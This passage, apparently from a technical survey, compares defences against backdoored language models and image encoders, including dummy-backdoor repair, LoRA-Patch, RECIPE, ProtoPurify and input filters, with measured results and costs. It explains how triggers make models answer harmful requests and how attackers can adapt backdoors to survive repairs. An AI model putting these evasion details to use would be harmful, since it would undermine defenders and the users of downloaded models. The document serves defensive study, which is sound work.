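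$$e' = e + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_e \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(e)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(e) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(e')$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, $\epsilon$ sets the size of the nudge, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The nudge stands in for the unknown trigger. Computing it takes an extra forward pass and an extra backward pass down to the embeddings, so a CROW step needs roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary training step.

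Huo and colleagues used 100 clean samples, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 5.5$. On Llama 3 8B, the repair took 83 seconds but reduced average attack success only from 76.77% to 74.55%. Iwahana and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and also saw little improvement, so a stronger penalty alone probably wouldn't have helped.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

The dummy-backdoor method can be used when the defender doesn't know the original backdoor's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanisms, removing the second should also disable the original.

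Iwahana and colleagues first tested whether different backdoors share a mechanism. They planted two backdoors in the same model, both meant to make it answer harmful requests. For each backdoor, they computed the trigger-activated change (described earlier) by averaging the shift in a layer's hidden state over 50 prompts. They then compared the directions of the two average shifts. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

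The two backdoors could resemble each other only because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers. To test this, the researchers compared them with a jailbreak suffix, a string that makes a model comply without a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods produced closely matching answers, the backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. That is a small sample, but the repair results are stronger evidence that the backdoors have more in common than their answers.

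To repair a downloaded model, the user:

1. trains a LoRA adapter on 200 harmful requests that contain a chosen word, such as "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals;
2. trains the model further on 200 harmful requests that contain the word, now paired with refusals.

With batches of eight and five passes over the data, this comes to 250 training steps in the first stage and 125 in the second. On a single RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, the two stages together took 7 minutes 8 seconds for Qwen 2.5 7B, 7 minutes 55 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 8 minutes 28 seconds for Mistral 7B. The researchers also tested Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights but didn't time them. The 32-billion-weight model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits, so it wouldn't fit on the same card without quantization.

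The next table compares the repairs on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent, then GPT-4o's score out of 10 for the helpfulness of the model's answers to ordinary questions. BEEAR searches for a change to one inner layer that makes the model comply with harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse despite that change.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Unusual grammar |
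|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 / 5.30 | 92.93 / 5.21 | 77.78 / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 / 5.40 | 87.88 / 5.44 | 24.24 / 5.32 |
| Pruning half the adapter's weights | 74.75 / 5.49 | 91.92 / 5.03 | 70.71 / 5.31 |
| CROW | 75.76 / 5.16 | 90.91 / 5.31 | 76.77 / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 / 1.59 | 58.59 / 4.74 | 16.16 / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01 / 5.44 | 7.07 / 5.42 | 2.02 / 5.19 |

The test used 99 harmful requests, so 1.01% means one request got through. Mistral 7B lost more ability than Llama. Its helpfulness score fell by about half a point under each attack, for example from 4.63 to 4.04.

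The method seems to work because of the planted dummy backdoor, since fine-tuning on refusals alone did much worse. A model that already refuses harmful requests without a trigger has little to learn from more refusals. Once it has learned to comply when a prompt contains "BadMagic", the same refusals produce a large loss, and training has to change whatever made it comply.

A user who fine-tunes on suspect data can skip the separate planting stage by mixing the dummy samples into the training set. This version removed three unknown backdoors at once with one dummy. On Llama, the backdoors' success rates fell from 66–96% to at most 3.03%.

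The main weakness is that the user has to guess the attacker's goal. When the dummy made the model insult the user but the real backdoor made it answer harmful requests, the real backdoor's success rate fell only from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and didn't fall at all on Mistral. Planting a dummy for each plausible goal would multiply the training time and could damage the model. Removing a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests also requires a collection of harmful answers, which some organisations won't want to keep.

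Iwahana and colleagues didn't test an attacker who designs a backdoor to work differently inside the model. They also didn't measure whether the repaired model refuses harmless questions that sound harmful, which is a real possibility because the last training stage contains only refusals.

### Correcting a suspect adapter as it runs

LoRA-Patch is for a user who trusts the base model but not an adapter downloaded for it. It leaves both sets of weights unchanged and corrects the hidden states while the model runs.

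The user runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model, with and without the adapter. At each layer, the user subtracts the average hidden state for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. The result is a refusal direction, along which the model separates requests it should refuse from the rest. Huo and colleagues found that backdoored adapters moved this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did, especially in the late layers.

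Let $b$ be the base model's refusal direction at some layer and $c$ the direction with the adapter, both scaled to length one. The part of $c$ that the base model doesn't share is

$$o = c - (c^{\top}b)\,b$$

The patch scales $o$ to length one, giving $\hat o$, and changes each hidden state $h$ in the last eight layers to

$$h' = h + 1.1\,b + 0.6\,\hat o$$

Most of the correction pushes the model to refuse the way the base model does. The smaller term adjusts that push to suit the adapter.

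The next table gives results on Llama 3 8B, averaged over five attacks, with adapters trained for school maths problems. The times exclude loading the model.

| Repair | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) | Attack success (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.77 | 72.27 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 maths problems | 48.80 | 21.59 | 78.38 | 69.40 |
| Pruning 30% of weights | 19.71 | 18.78 | 80.20 | 71.87 |
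| CROW | 82.78 | 24.36 | 74.55 | 69.60 |
| LoRA-Patch | 14.79 | 22.89 | 38.97 | 70.27 |

(The paper labels the pruning method "Fine-Pruning", but it is a different technique, called Wanda, with no fine-tuning afterwards.)

LoRA-Patch is the fastest repair because it needs only forward passes, though it doesn't save memory. It is also the only repair in this comparison that made much difference, but it did not fix the backdoor, which still worked 39% of the time. On Mistral 7B, the backdoor worked 50.11% of the time on average. With adapters for a general-knowledge quiz, that model's rate was 71.12%, down from 78.59%.

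The choice of harmless prompts may partly explain the weakness. The main test used 200 maths problems, so the measured direction may partly reflect the difference between maths and other text. When the researchers used general instructions instead, average attack success on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.97% to about 23%, and accuracy rose slightly. General instructions are therefore a better starting choice, and they are also easier to find than clean data for a particular task.

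The choice of layers matters even more. Applying the patch to the middle layers stopped all the attacks but reduced maths accuracy to zero. Applying it to the early layers also reduced accuracy to zero but raised the attack success rate to 100%, probably because garbled answers contain no refusal and so count as successes.

An attacker can also train the adapter to keep its refusal directions close to the base model's. With a random-word trigger, this raised attack success after patching from 21.21% to 60.61%. All five attacks in the tests aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests. LoRA-Patch pushes the model towards refusal, which may not stop other kinds of backdoor, such as one that makes the model misjudge film reviews.

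### Why a repair works on one backdoor and fails on another

CROW did well in part of another test, though it looks nearly useless in the two tables above. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests four defences on two kinds of poisoning. Dirty-label attacks, such as BadNets, relabel the poisoned samples. Clean-label attacks, such as SIG, put the trigger only on samples that already have the target label. The next table gives average attack success over three datasets and three trigger types.

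| Defence | Dirty-label (%) | Clean-label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CROW | 15.6 | 90.6 |
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 |

RepGuard and DeCE are meant to reshape the model's internal representations so that the trigger no longer dominates them. None of the four defenses dealt with both kinds of poisoning.

To find out why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that each is easier to interpret than the original numbers. They compared a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. Let $g$ be the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct one. The part of the change that appears only when a poisoned model meets the trigger is

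$$I = (g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - g_{\text{poisoned, clean}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, clean}})$$

where the first word of each subscript describes the model and the second the input. In one dirty-label attack, the total change was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and $I$ for 18.2.

They then sorted the features that contributed most to the change into types, based on when each feature was active. The table gives an example of each type, with its average activation.

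| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

On a news-sorting task, interaction features made up 27 to 35 of the top 60 features in dirty-label attacks, but only 10 to 16 in clean-label ones. Mixed features, which the model also uses for ordinary text, made up 9 to 13 in dirty-label attacks and 23 to 26 in clean-label ones. A dirty-label backdoor therefore behaves more like a separate switch, which CROW and BEEAR can detect as an abnormal change. A clean-label backdoor strengthens features the model already uses, so these methods have a less abrupt change to penalise.

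Zeng and colleagues tested whether these features matter by resetting suspicious ones to reference values while the model ran. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the public base model as the reference, this reduced average attack success to below 10% for both kinds of poisoning. The result shows that the features carry the backdoor, but the method isn't yet a practical repair. The researchers reported results for the setting that gave the lowest attack success with little loss of accuracy, and a user couldn't find that setting without knowing the trigger. The user also needs a sparse autoencoder trained for the same model, and the one in the news-sorting analysis had 131,000 features.

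The explanation is plausible but doesn't account for all the evidence. The backdoors that Iwahana and colleagues planted also paired triggered requests with the wrong response, making them equivalent to dirty-label attacks, yet CROW barely affected them. Differences in training settings or in how firmly the backdoor was planted may matter as much as the labels. The figures for the four defences also need some caution, because the paper presents them as results for Llama 3.1 8B, but the attack success rates it lists without a defence largely match those it gives elsewhere for Gemma 2 9B.

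Newer backdoors can survive several of these repairs, so a user who doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model has can't assume that any one repair has worked.

### Repair by the hub

Each repair so far leaves the work to the user. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proposed that the maintainers of a hub such as Hugging Face should repair a pre-trained model once, before anyone downloads it. A maintainer doesn't know what users will do with the model and has no data from their tasks, so the method, called RECIPE, uses only unlabelled text. It continues pre-training while shrinking the weights:

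$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \lVert W_i \rVert + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}$ is the original pre-training loss and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of layers whose weights $W_i$ the maintainer wants to shrink. The penalty weakens everything in those layers, and the pre-training loss restores whatever clean text needs. The backdoor gets no such support. Both parts are necessary. Without the penalty, the BadPre backdoor survived, as described above. Without the pre-training loss, its success fell to 19.85%, but accuracy on film reviews dropped from 91.54% to 82.59%.

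With 20,000 texts, RECIPE cut the success rate of the best trigger in the NeuBA-poisoned BERT from 99.88% to 8.10%, averaged over three tasks. That is close to the rate at which an ordinary classifier would make the same mistakes. Much less text was often enough. On film reviews, the best BadPre trigger succeeded 12.62% of the time when RECIPE used 500 texts and 14.86% when it used 50.

A hub that repaired every model would also alter the clean ones. Clean BERT lost almost no accuracy on film reviews, but clean RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.08%. Repairing only the models that a scanner flags would limit the damage but could leave missed backdoors in place. The hub would also have to publish the repaired file as a separate version, because its hash would no longer match the original's. Adapters trained for the original might work less well with the repaired version.

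The experiments used models far smaller than today's language models. BERT has about 110 million weights, so training all of them takes only about 2 GB of memory, not counting activations. The same approach on a model with 7 billion weights would take the 112 GB calculated earlier if the maintainer trained all of them. A hub could do that for its most popular models, but probably not for every upload.

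### Repair as a paid service

Chen and colleagues propose a service that repairs customers' models one at a time but shares most of the work among them. Their method, ProtoPurify, relies on different backdoors changing a model's weights in similar directions. For each base model, the service trains many pairs of models in advance, with one model in each pair trained on a clean dataset and the other on the same data with a known attack added. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's leaves mostly the effect of the backdoor. The service averages these differences for each dataset to get a prototype.

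When a customer submits a model, the service subtracts the public base model's weights from it and picks the prototype that points in the most similar direction. It finds the layer at which the similarity rises sharply and leaves the layers below it alone. In each remaining weight matrix, it splits the customer's update $\Delta W$ into separate components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}$$

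Here $\lambda_i$ is a singular value, as in Z-PEFT, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ give the component's direction. The service multiplies $\lambda_i$ by $1-\alpha$ for components that match the prototype unusually well. Chen and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1 worked best, and that values above 1 quickly destroyed the model's accuracy.

ProtoPurify takes 5 to 10 minutes per customer and involves no training. Some methods that train each model take hundreds of minutes, according to the paper, but the dummy backdoor takes about as long as ProtoPurify. ProtoPurify's clearer advantage is that the service doesn't need to know the attacker's goal. Prototypes built from classification tasks also worked on chat models. In one such test on Llama 3 8B, attack success fell from 99.0% to 8.0%, and clean performance fell from 97.5% to 94.5%.

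On film reviews, ProtoPurify cut the success rate of the attack that fine-tuning had removed only with a large loss of accuracy from 100% to 4.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 91.3%. Some results were worse than those in the paper's summary, which gives success rates below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in clean performance. On a dataset of emotions, one attack still succeeded 11.7% of the time and accuracy fell by almost nine points. On Mistral 7B, the same kind of attack succeeded 33.1% of the time on a task of comparing two sentences. The method also lowered the accuracy of models without a backdoor by 1.6 points on one dataset and 2.6 on another.

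The service can reuse its prototypes for every customer whose model has the same architecture and base model, but it has to build new ones for each new base model. It also has to trust the base model, because any backdoor already there cancels out in the subtraction and stays in the repaired version.

The customer has to hand over the model's weights, but not training data or clean samples. Organisations that run models only on their own machines may reasonably refuse. The weights may be the product they sell. They can also reveal memorised training text, which matters if a hospital has fine-tuned the model on patient records. Sending only the adapter makes the upload smaller but doesn't reduce this risk, because the adapter holds what the model learned from the records.

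The customer also has to trust the returned model, because a dishonest or compromised service could insert a backdoor. This is easier to check for with ProtoPurify than with most repairs, because ProtoPurify only weakens components that were already in the update. The customer can split the returned update in the same way and look for components that are new or stronger.

A service could avoid sending weights by publishing its prototypes and letting customers run the last steps themselves, since those steps need no training. But attackers would also see the prototypes. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who had the exact prototype and strengthened the matching components by 20% in advance. After repair, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Strengthening the components further damaged the model too much to be useful. However, this attacker only amplified an existing backdoor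 and didn't try to build one that avoids the prototype's direction.

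## Filtering inputs while the model runs

The repairs in the previous section need access to the model's weights or hidden states. A user who lacks that access or doesn't trust the repair can leave the model unchanged and inspect each input as it arrives. Some filters reject suspicious inputs, while others try to undo the trigger's effect so that the model can still give a useful answer. Most need little or no training, but they make every prediction slower.

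### An early version for text

Masking-differential prompting hides random words in a text and measures how much the model's output changes. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduces the method for a user with little computing power and only 16 labelled samples per class. The user doesn't change the model's weights. To classify a film review, the user adds an unfinished sentence such as "the movie is ___" and checks which word the model predicts for the blank.

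For each labelled sample, the filter first stores the model's probabilities for every possible word in that blank. With two classes, this gives 32 reference points. When a new review arrives, the filter measures how far its probabilities are from each reference point and ranks the 32 by distance. It then hides a random word, repeats the measurement and checks how much the ranking has changed. If the review contains the trigger "cf", hiding "cf" changes the ranking much more than hiding most other words does. The filter flags a review when the size of the change varies too much from one hidden word to another.

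On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the filter wrongly rejected at most 5.33% of clean reviews and missed at most 4.78% of triggered ones across five attacks. ONION missed between 7.39% and 32.56% of the triggered reviews. The researchers searched for the best settings for each defence, which would be harder for a user with no triggered reviews to test on.

The paper also proves that an attacker faces a dilemma. In a simplified case with two possible output words and one trigger word in a text of $n$ words, an attack escapes the filter only if

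$$|h(\kappa^+) - h(\kappa^-)| \leq \frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,\gamma$$

Here $\kappa^+$ is the model's confidence in the attacker's class when the trigger is visible, and $\kappa^-$ is its confidence when the trigger is hidden. The function $h$ turns each confidence into a distance from a reference point, and $\gamma$ is the filter's threshold. A strong trigger makes the left side large, so the filter catches it. But the right side grows with the length of the text, from 4.25 times $\gamma$ for 17 words to about 20 times $\gamma$ for 401 words. Hiding one word at a time therefore protects long documents much less, because the hidden word is rarely the trigger.

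### Masking a picture piece by piece

In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to image encoders. They found that a trigger draws almost all of the encoder's attention, so covering other parts of the picture barely changes its features. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the features change abruptly to those of the picture's real content. A clean picture's features change gradually as more of it is covered.

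For each incoming picture, the filter:

1. divides the picture into a 16 by 16 grid, which gives 256 patches;
2. covers the patches one at a time in random order, stopping when three quarters are covered, because even a clean picture's features change sharply after that;
3. runs each masked picture through the encoder, which takes about 192 extra passes;
4. measures how close together the first five sets of features are;
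5. uses that distance to set a radius, and groups all the features with DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that T-Core also uses;
6. flags the picture if the features form more than one cluster.

If $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the first $k$ sets of features, with $k = 5$ by default, the radius is

$$r = s \cdot \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big(1-\cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

The scaling factor $s$ is 5 for the smaller encoders in the tests and 50 for the large pre-trained ones. If the first five sets of features from a clean picture are 0.004 apart on average, the radius with $s = 5$ is 0.02, and DBSCAN links all the features into one cluster as long as each later step is smaller than that. For a picture with a trigger, the first five sets might be only 0.0002 apart, which gives a radius of 0.001. A jump of 0.3 when the trigger fails splits the features into two clusters.

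The method needs no training, clean data or second model. The next table shows its results. BadCLIP attacks CLIP with an optimised patch. BadVision uses a faint pattern over the whole picture to attack the image encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, which writes captions. Where a cell has two values, the first is without the filter and the second is with it. Every rejected clean picture counts as an error in clean accuracy.

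| Attack and model | Triggered pictures flagged (%) | Clean pictures flagged (%) | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Added time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.78 | 17.38 | 99.48 / 4.53 | 79.11 / 65.69 | 0.031 |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.75 | 19.18 | 83.05 / 7.59 | 74.99 / 55.95 | 0.032 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 93.08 | 28.38 | 99.61 / 6.92 | 57.48 / 42.49 | 0.219 |
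| BadCLIP, CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.84 | 25.76 | 99.99 / 4.12 | 61.39 / 46.92 | 0.201 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00 | 23.78 | 99.00 / 3.00 | 85.30 / 68.68 (caption score) | 3.225 |

The low detection rate for DRUPE is less serious than it looks, because only about half of the 109 triggered pictures that the filter missed set off the backdoor. The accuracy of 55.95% looks too low. According to the paper's figures, the filter accepted 9,860 of 11,998 clean pictures and the model labelled 78.03% of those correctly, which gives an accuracy of 64%.

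False alarms are the main weakness. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 pictures a day and ten of them carry a trigger. At the BadEncoder rates, the filter would catch nine or ten of the ten but also flag about 1,740 clean pictures. Fewer than one in 180 flagged pictures would have a trigger, so someone checking them by hand might soon stop looking carefully.

A coarser grid, with 8 by 8 patches, needs only about 48 passes and cut false alarms for BadCLIP on the vision transformer from 25.76% to 6.67%. Detection also fell, from 95.84% to 86.4%, so the filter missed about three times as many triggered pictures. Many users would probably still prefer the coarser grid because it takes a quarter of the computation and rejects far fewer legitimate pictures.

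When Huang and colleagues compressed pictures to a JPEG quality below 40, the filter could no longer detect the BadCLIP trigger on the vision transformer, so a firm whose website compresses uploads should test the filter on compressed pictures. The researchers didn't test an attacker who knows about the masking. Such an attacker might train a trigger to weaken gradually as patches disappear, so that the features never jump.

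### Comparing an encoder with trusted ones

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses other encoders to check whether the suspect encoder has represented a picture correctly. (ProtoPurify is by a different team.) The name comes from the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. If two trusted encoders place a picture among dogs and the suspect encoder places it among birds, the disagreement is a sign of a trigger.

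The defence needs only the features that the suspect encoder returns, not its weights, its training data or any examples of the attack. The default setup uses two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, as references. Different encoders produce features of different lengths that can't be compared directly, so the user trains a network to bring them into a common form. For a suspect encoder's features $z$ and the features $r_1, \dots, r_K$ from $K$ references, the network's compatibility score is

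$$-E(z, r_1, \dots, r_K) = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(\tilde z, \tilde r_k) + \beta$$

where $\tilde z$ and $\tilde r_k$ are the converted features, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. Training uses clean pictures. The network learns to give a high score when all the features come from the same picture and a low score when some come from a different one. A triggered picture should resemble the second case, because the backdoor supplies the features of something that isn't there.

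Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal scoring function, the average gap between matched and mismatched features is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the references. Mismatches are therefore easier to detect when the encoders have more in common. But the proof covers only mismatched features taken from random other pictures, and an attacker can choose a target similar to the true class. A trigger that makes the model mistake a red squirrel for a grey one would probably cause much less disagreement between the encoders than one that makes it mistake a dog for a plane.

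The defence can also repair a picture's features instead of rejecting the picture. The user trains a version of the network to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's features, with the references as a guide. At prediction time, this network moves the features in small steps towards values that fit the references, and the classifier then uses the repaired features.

In tests on ImageNet, repair reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean pictures was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence. Huang and colleagues achieved similarly low attack success but lost 13 points or more of clean accuracy by rejecting pictures.

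For detection, the paper reports AUROC but no false-alarm rate. In one set of tests, AUROC was 0.9999 for an attack on CLIP and 0.9988 for an attack called Noisy-Alignment. Both are nearly perfect, but users would still have to use their own clean pictures to choose a threshold and measure how many it rejects.

Setting up the defence requires training a network with 12 transformer layers and a width of 1,536, or about 340 million weights. That is around four times as many as in the vision transformer it protects in the main tests. At 16 bytes per weight, training takes about 5.4 GB of memory before activations. The network runs quickly because it processes only three sets of features per picture, while the encoder processes 197 tokens. By that count, one pass through the network takes about a seventeenth of the arithmetic of an encoder pass.

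Detection therefore takes about three encoder passes, one for the suspect encoder and one for each of the two references. Repair with the default 20 steps runs the network roughly 75 times, which brings the total to the equivalent of seven or eight encoder passes. Using only two steps would avoid most of the repair computation, but accuracy on pictures with the Noisy-Alignment trigger fell to 11.2% in that test.

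The references have to be trustworthy. In a test with four references, corrupting only SigLIP2 raised attack success from zero to 25.7% and cut accuracy from 62.5% to about 33%. Corrupting any other single reference did little harm, but corrupting both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised attack success to 70.3%.

If the small firm has two good encoders that it trusts, it could train its classification head on one of them and discard the suspect encoder. That would be simpler and would make each prediction faster. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder is part of a larger system that the user can't rebuild, or when it captures something about a specialised kind of picture that the trusted encoders miss. In the second case, however, the trusted encoders may also be less reliable for checking its features.

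### When filtering takes longer than cleaning

Zhang and colleagues excluded filters from their main comparison partly because, according to earlier work, some increase the computation for each prediction by up to two orders of magnitude. The default version of BackdoorIDS, which needs about 192 extra passes, is one such filter.

Whether this matters depends on how many predictions the user makes. If a filter adds $q$ passes of $t$ seconds each, and a one-off cleaning takes $T$ seconds, the filter has used more time than the cleaning after

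$$n = \frac{T}{q\,t}$$

queries. T-Core took 1,102 seconds to clean the small firm's type of model. Suppose a filter adds 100 passes of 5 milliseconds, one after another. Each query then takes an extra half second, and the total passes 1,102 seconds after about 2,200 queries. A firm that sorts 50 pictures a day would get there in about six weeks, but one that sorts 10,000 a day would get there in under six hours.

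The result depends heavily on the assumption that passes run one after another. A graphics card can process many masked pictures at once, and Huang and colleagues measured only 31 milliseconds for all the passes on a ResNet-18. At that speed, the filter's total time would match T-Core's after about 35,600 queries. But they used an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card, and a small device would be closer to the slower figure. With LLaVA-1.5, the filter added 3.2 seconds to a prediction that already took 9.9 seconds. The increase was only about a third because the masked pictures go through the image encoder but not the much larger language model.

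The comparison overstates the break-even point because T-Core's time includes training the final classifier, which the user would have to do anyway. It also doesn't account for how much a delay matters in each application. A half-second delay may be harmless for wildlife photographs that someone will look at next week, but unacceptable for a camera that reads traffic signs.

### The backdoor stays in the model

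The main objection to filters is that they leave the backdoor in place. Zhang and colleagues wanted a classifier that is safe by itself, because a filter protects the model only from inputs that pass through the filter. If someone copies the model to another product without the filter, the backdoor works there at full strength. Someone might also switch the filter off to save time, or raise its threshold after too many complaints about rejected pictures.

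An attacker can also try repeatedly. BadEncoder attacks still succeed 4.53% of the time, so an attacker who submits different triggered pictures might expect one success in about 22 attempts. A cleaned model can have a similar weakness, since T-Core often left attack success at a few per cent. The filter at least records the failed attempts, and the user could identify the trigger from a run of flagged pictures with the same square in the corner. The user could then test repairs against the real trigger, which is not available to the methods in the previous section.

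A filter may be the only option for a user who reaches a model only through an online interface, because the provider holds the weights. Which filters the user can run depends on what the interface returns. BackdoorIDS and the Platonic Defense need the encoder's features, and masking-differential prompting needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If the service returns only a label, the user could try PatchProcessing, an older filter that removes or shuffles parts of a picture and checks whether the label changes. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it caught between 41% and 84% of pictures containing a trigger and wrongly flagged 23% to 32% of clean ones.

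The price per query can also reverse the ranking. If the provider charges for each picture, BackdoorIDS multiplies the bill by almost 200, or by about 50 with the coarser grid. The Platonic Defense sends each picture to the provider once and runs the references on the user's machine, although the user has to pay for the features needed to train the scoring network. If the provider replaces the encoder, the user has to collect those features and train the network again.

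## Resisting adversarial examples without retraining the whole model

The filters in the previous section respond to planted triggers, but adversarial examples fool even a clean model. The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples at every step and trains on them. It takes many times more compute than ordinary training, so a downstream user has to train only part of the model this way or find someone else to do the training.

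### The cost of adversarial training

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, give the usual formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ is the change to picture $x$, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any one colour value. Many tests set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, so the attacker can change each value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The inner part finds the change that hurts the current model most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it.

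Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + a\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y))\big)$$

where $a$ is the step size. Each of the $K$ steps needs a forward pass and a backward pass down to the pixels. Updating the weights takes one more of each, which makes $K+1$ pairs of passes per update, or eight when $K=7$.

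A careful implementation takes slightly less computation, because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights and so needs only two of the three matrix products in an ordinary training step. Each adversarial training step then takes $2K+3$ products instead of the usual 3, which is 5.7 times the work when $K=7$.

The measured gap between standard and adversarial training can be larger. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model*, cite earlier work in which a ResNet-18 took one hour to train on CIFAR-10 with standard training and more than 20 hours with adversarial training, on the same data-centre card. Adversarial training often needs more passes over the data as well as more work per pass. The small firm could still train its ResNet-18 this way if it can spare a card for a day.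 Training time is a more serious obstacle for larger encoders, or for a firm that has to repeat the training for every new task.

### Free and fast training

Researchers first tried to reduce the computation needed for the attack steps. "Free" adversarial training, from 2019, uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and trains on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can grow. "Fast" adversarial training replaces the $K$ steps with a single large one, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), so each update needs only two pairs of forward and backward passes. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reported 45% accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 after 6 minutes of fast training, a level that free training had taken 10 hours to reach. Part of the speedup came from lower-precision arithmetic and a shorter training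 schedule.

Fast training can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the single-step attack it trains on, but its accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses, sometimes to almost zero. This doesn't show up in the training loss. A user can catch it by running a multi-step attack on a few hundred held-out images after each pass over the data and keeping the last version that withstood the attack.

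Both methods still update every weight, so they save time but not memory.

### Why a new head isn't enough

A user who freezes the encoder can train the head on adversarial examples, but the head can use only the features that the encoder supplies. Let $E(x)$ be the encoder's features for picture $x$, and $d$ the difference between the average features of two classes. Along a direction $v$, compare the gap between the classes with the furthest that an attacker can move the picture:

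$$r(v) = \frac{|v^{\top}d|}{\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\,\big|v^{\top}\big(E(x+\delta)-E(x)\big)\big|}$$

Suppose birds and planes are 4 units apart along some direction and the attacker can move a bird by 3. The ratio of separation to movement is 1.33, and the bird can cross the midpoint to the planes' side. As with the detectors described earlier, rescaling the direction doesn't help. Training the head can find the direction with the best ratio, but improving that ratio requires changing the encoder or the picture before it reaches the encoder.

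Liu and colleagues measured this limit on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (planes and cars). The encoder was ViT-MAE-Large, a vision transformer with about 300 million weights. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of attacked pictures that the model still labels correctly, under a 20-step PGD attack and under AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks. Random guessing would score 50%.

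| What the user trains | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, on clean pictures | 99.54 | 19.14 | 2.11 |
| Head, adversarially | 97.28 | 65.76 | 45.28 |
| LoRA adapters, adversarially | 97.54 | 55.96 | 28.18 |
| Whole encoder, adversarially | 99.30 | 95.39 | 96.41 |

Adversarially training the head helps, but the classifier still does worse than random guessing under AutoAttack. Oddly, LoRA does worse than training the head alone, even though leaving the adapters at zero would give the head-only result. Poor training settings probably explain this.

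Training only the head also saves little computing. Each attack step still goes through the whole encoder and back to the pixels, so the total falls from $2K+3$ to about $2K+1$ products, a saving of 12% when $K=7$. The user can't store the features in advance either, since every attack step changes the picture.

### Adversarial training of a few weights

By the same count, adversarial training with LoRA saves only about 6% of the arithmetic, but it uses less memory. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained this way also remain less robust than models with every weight trained.

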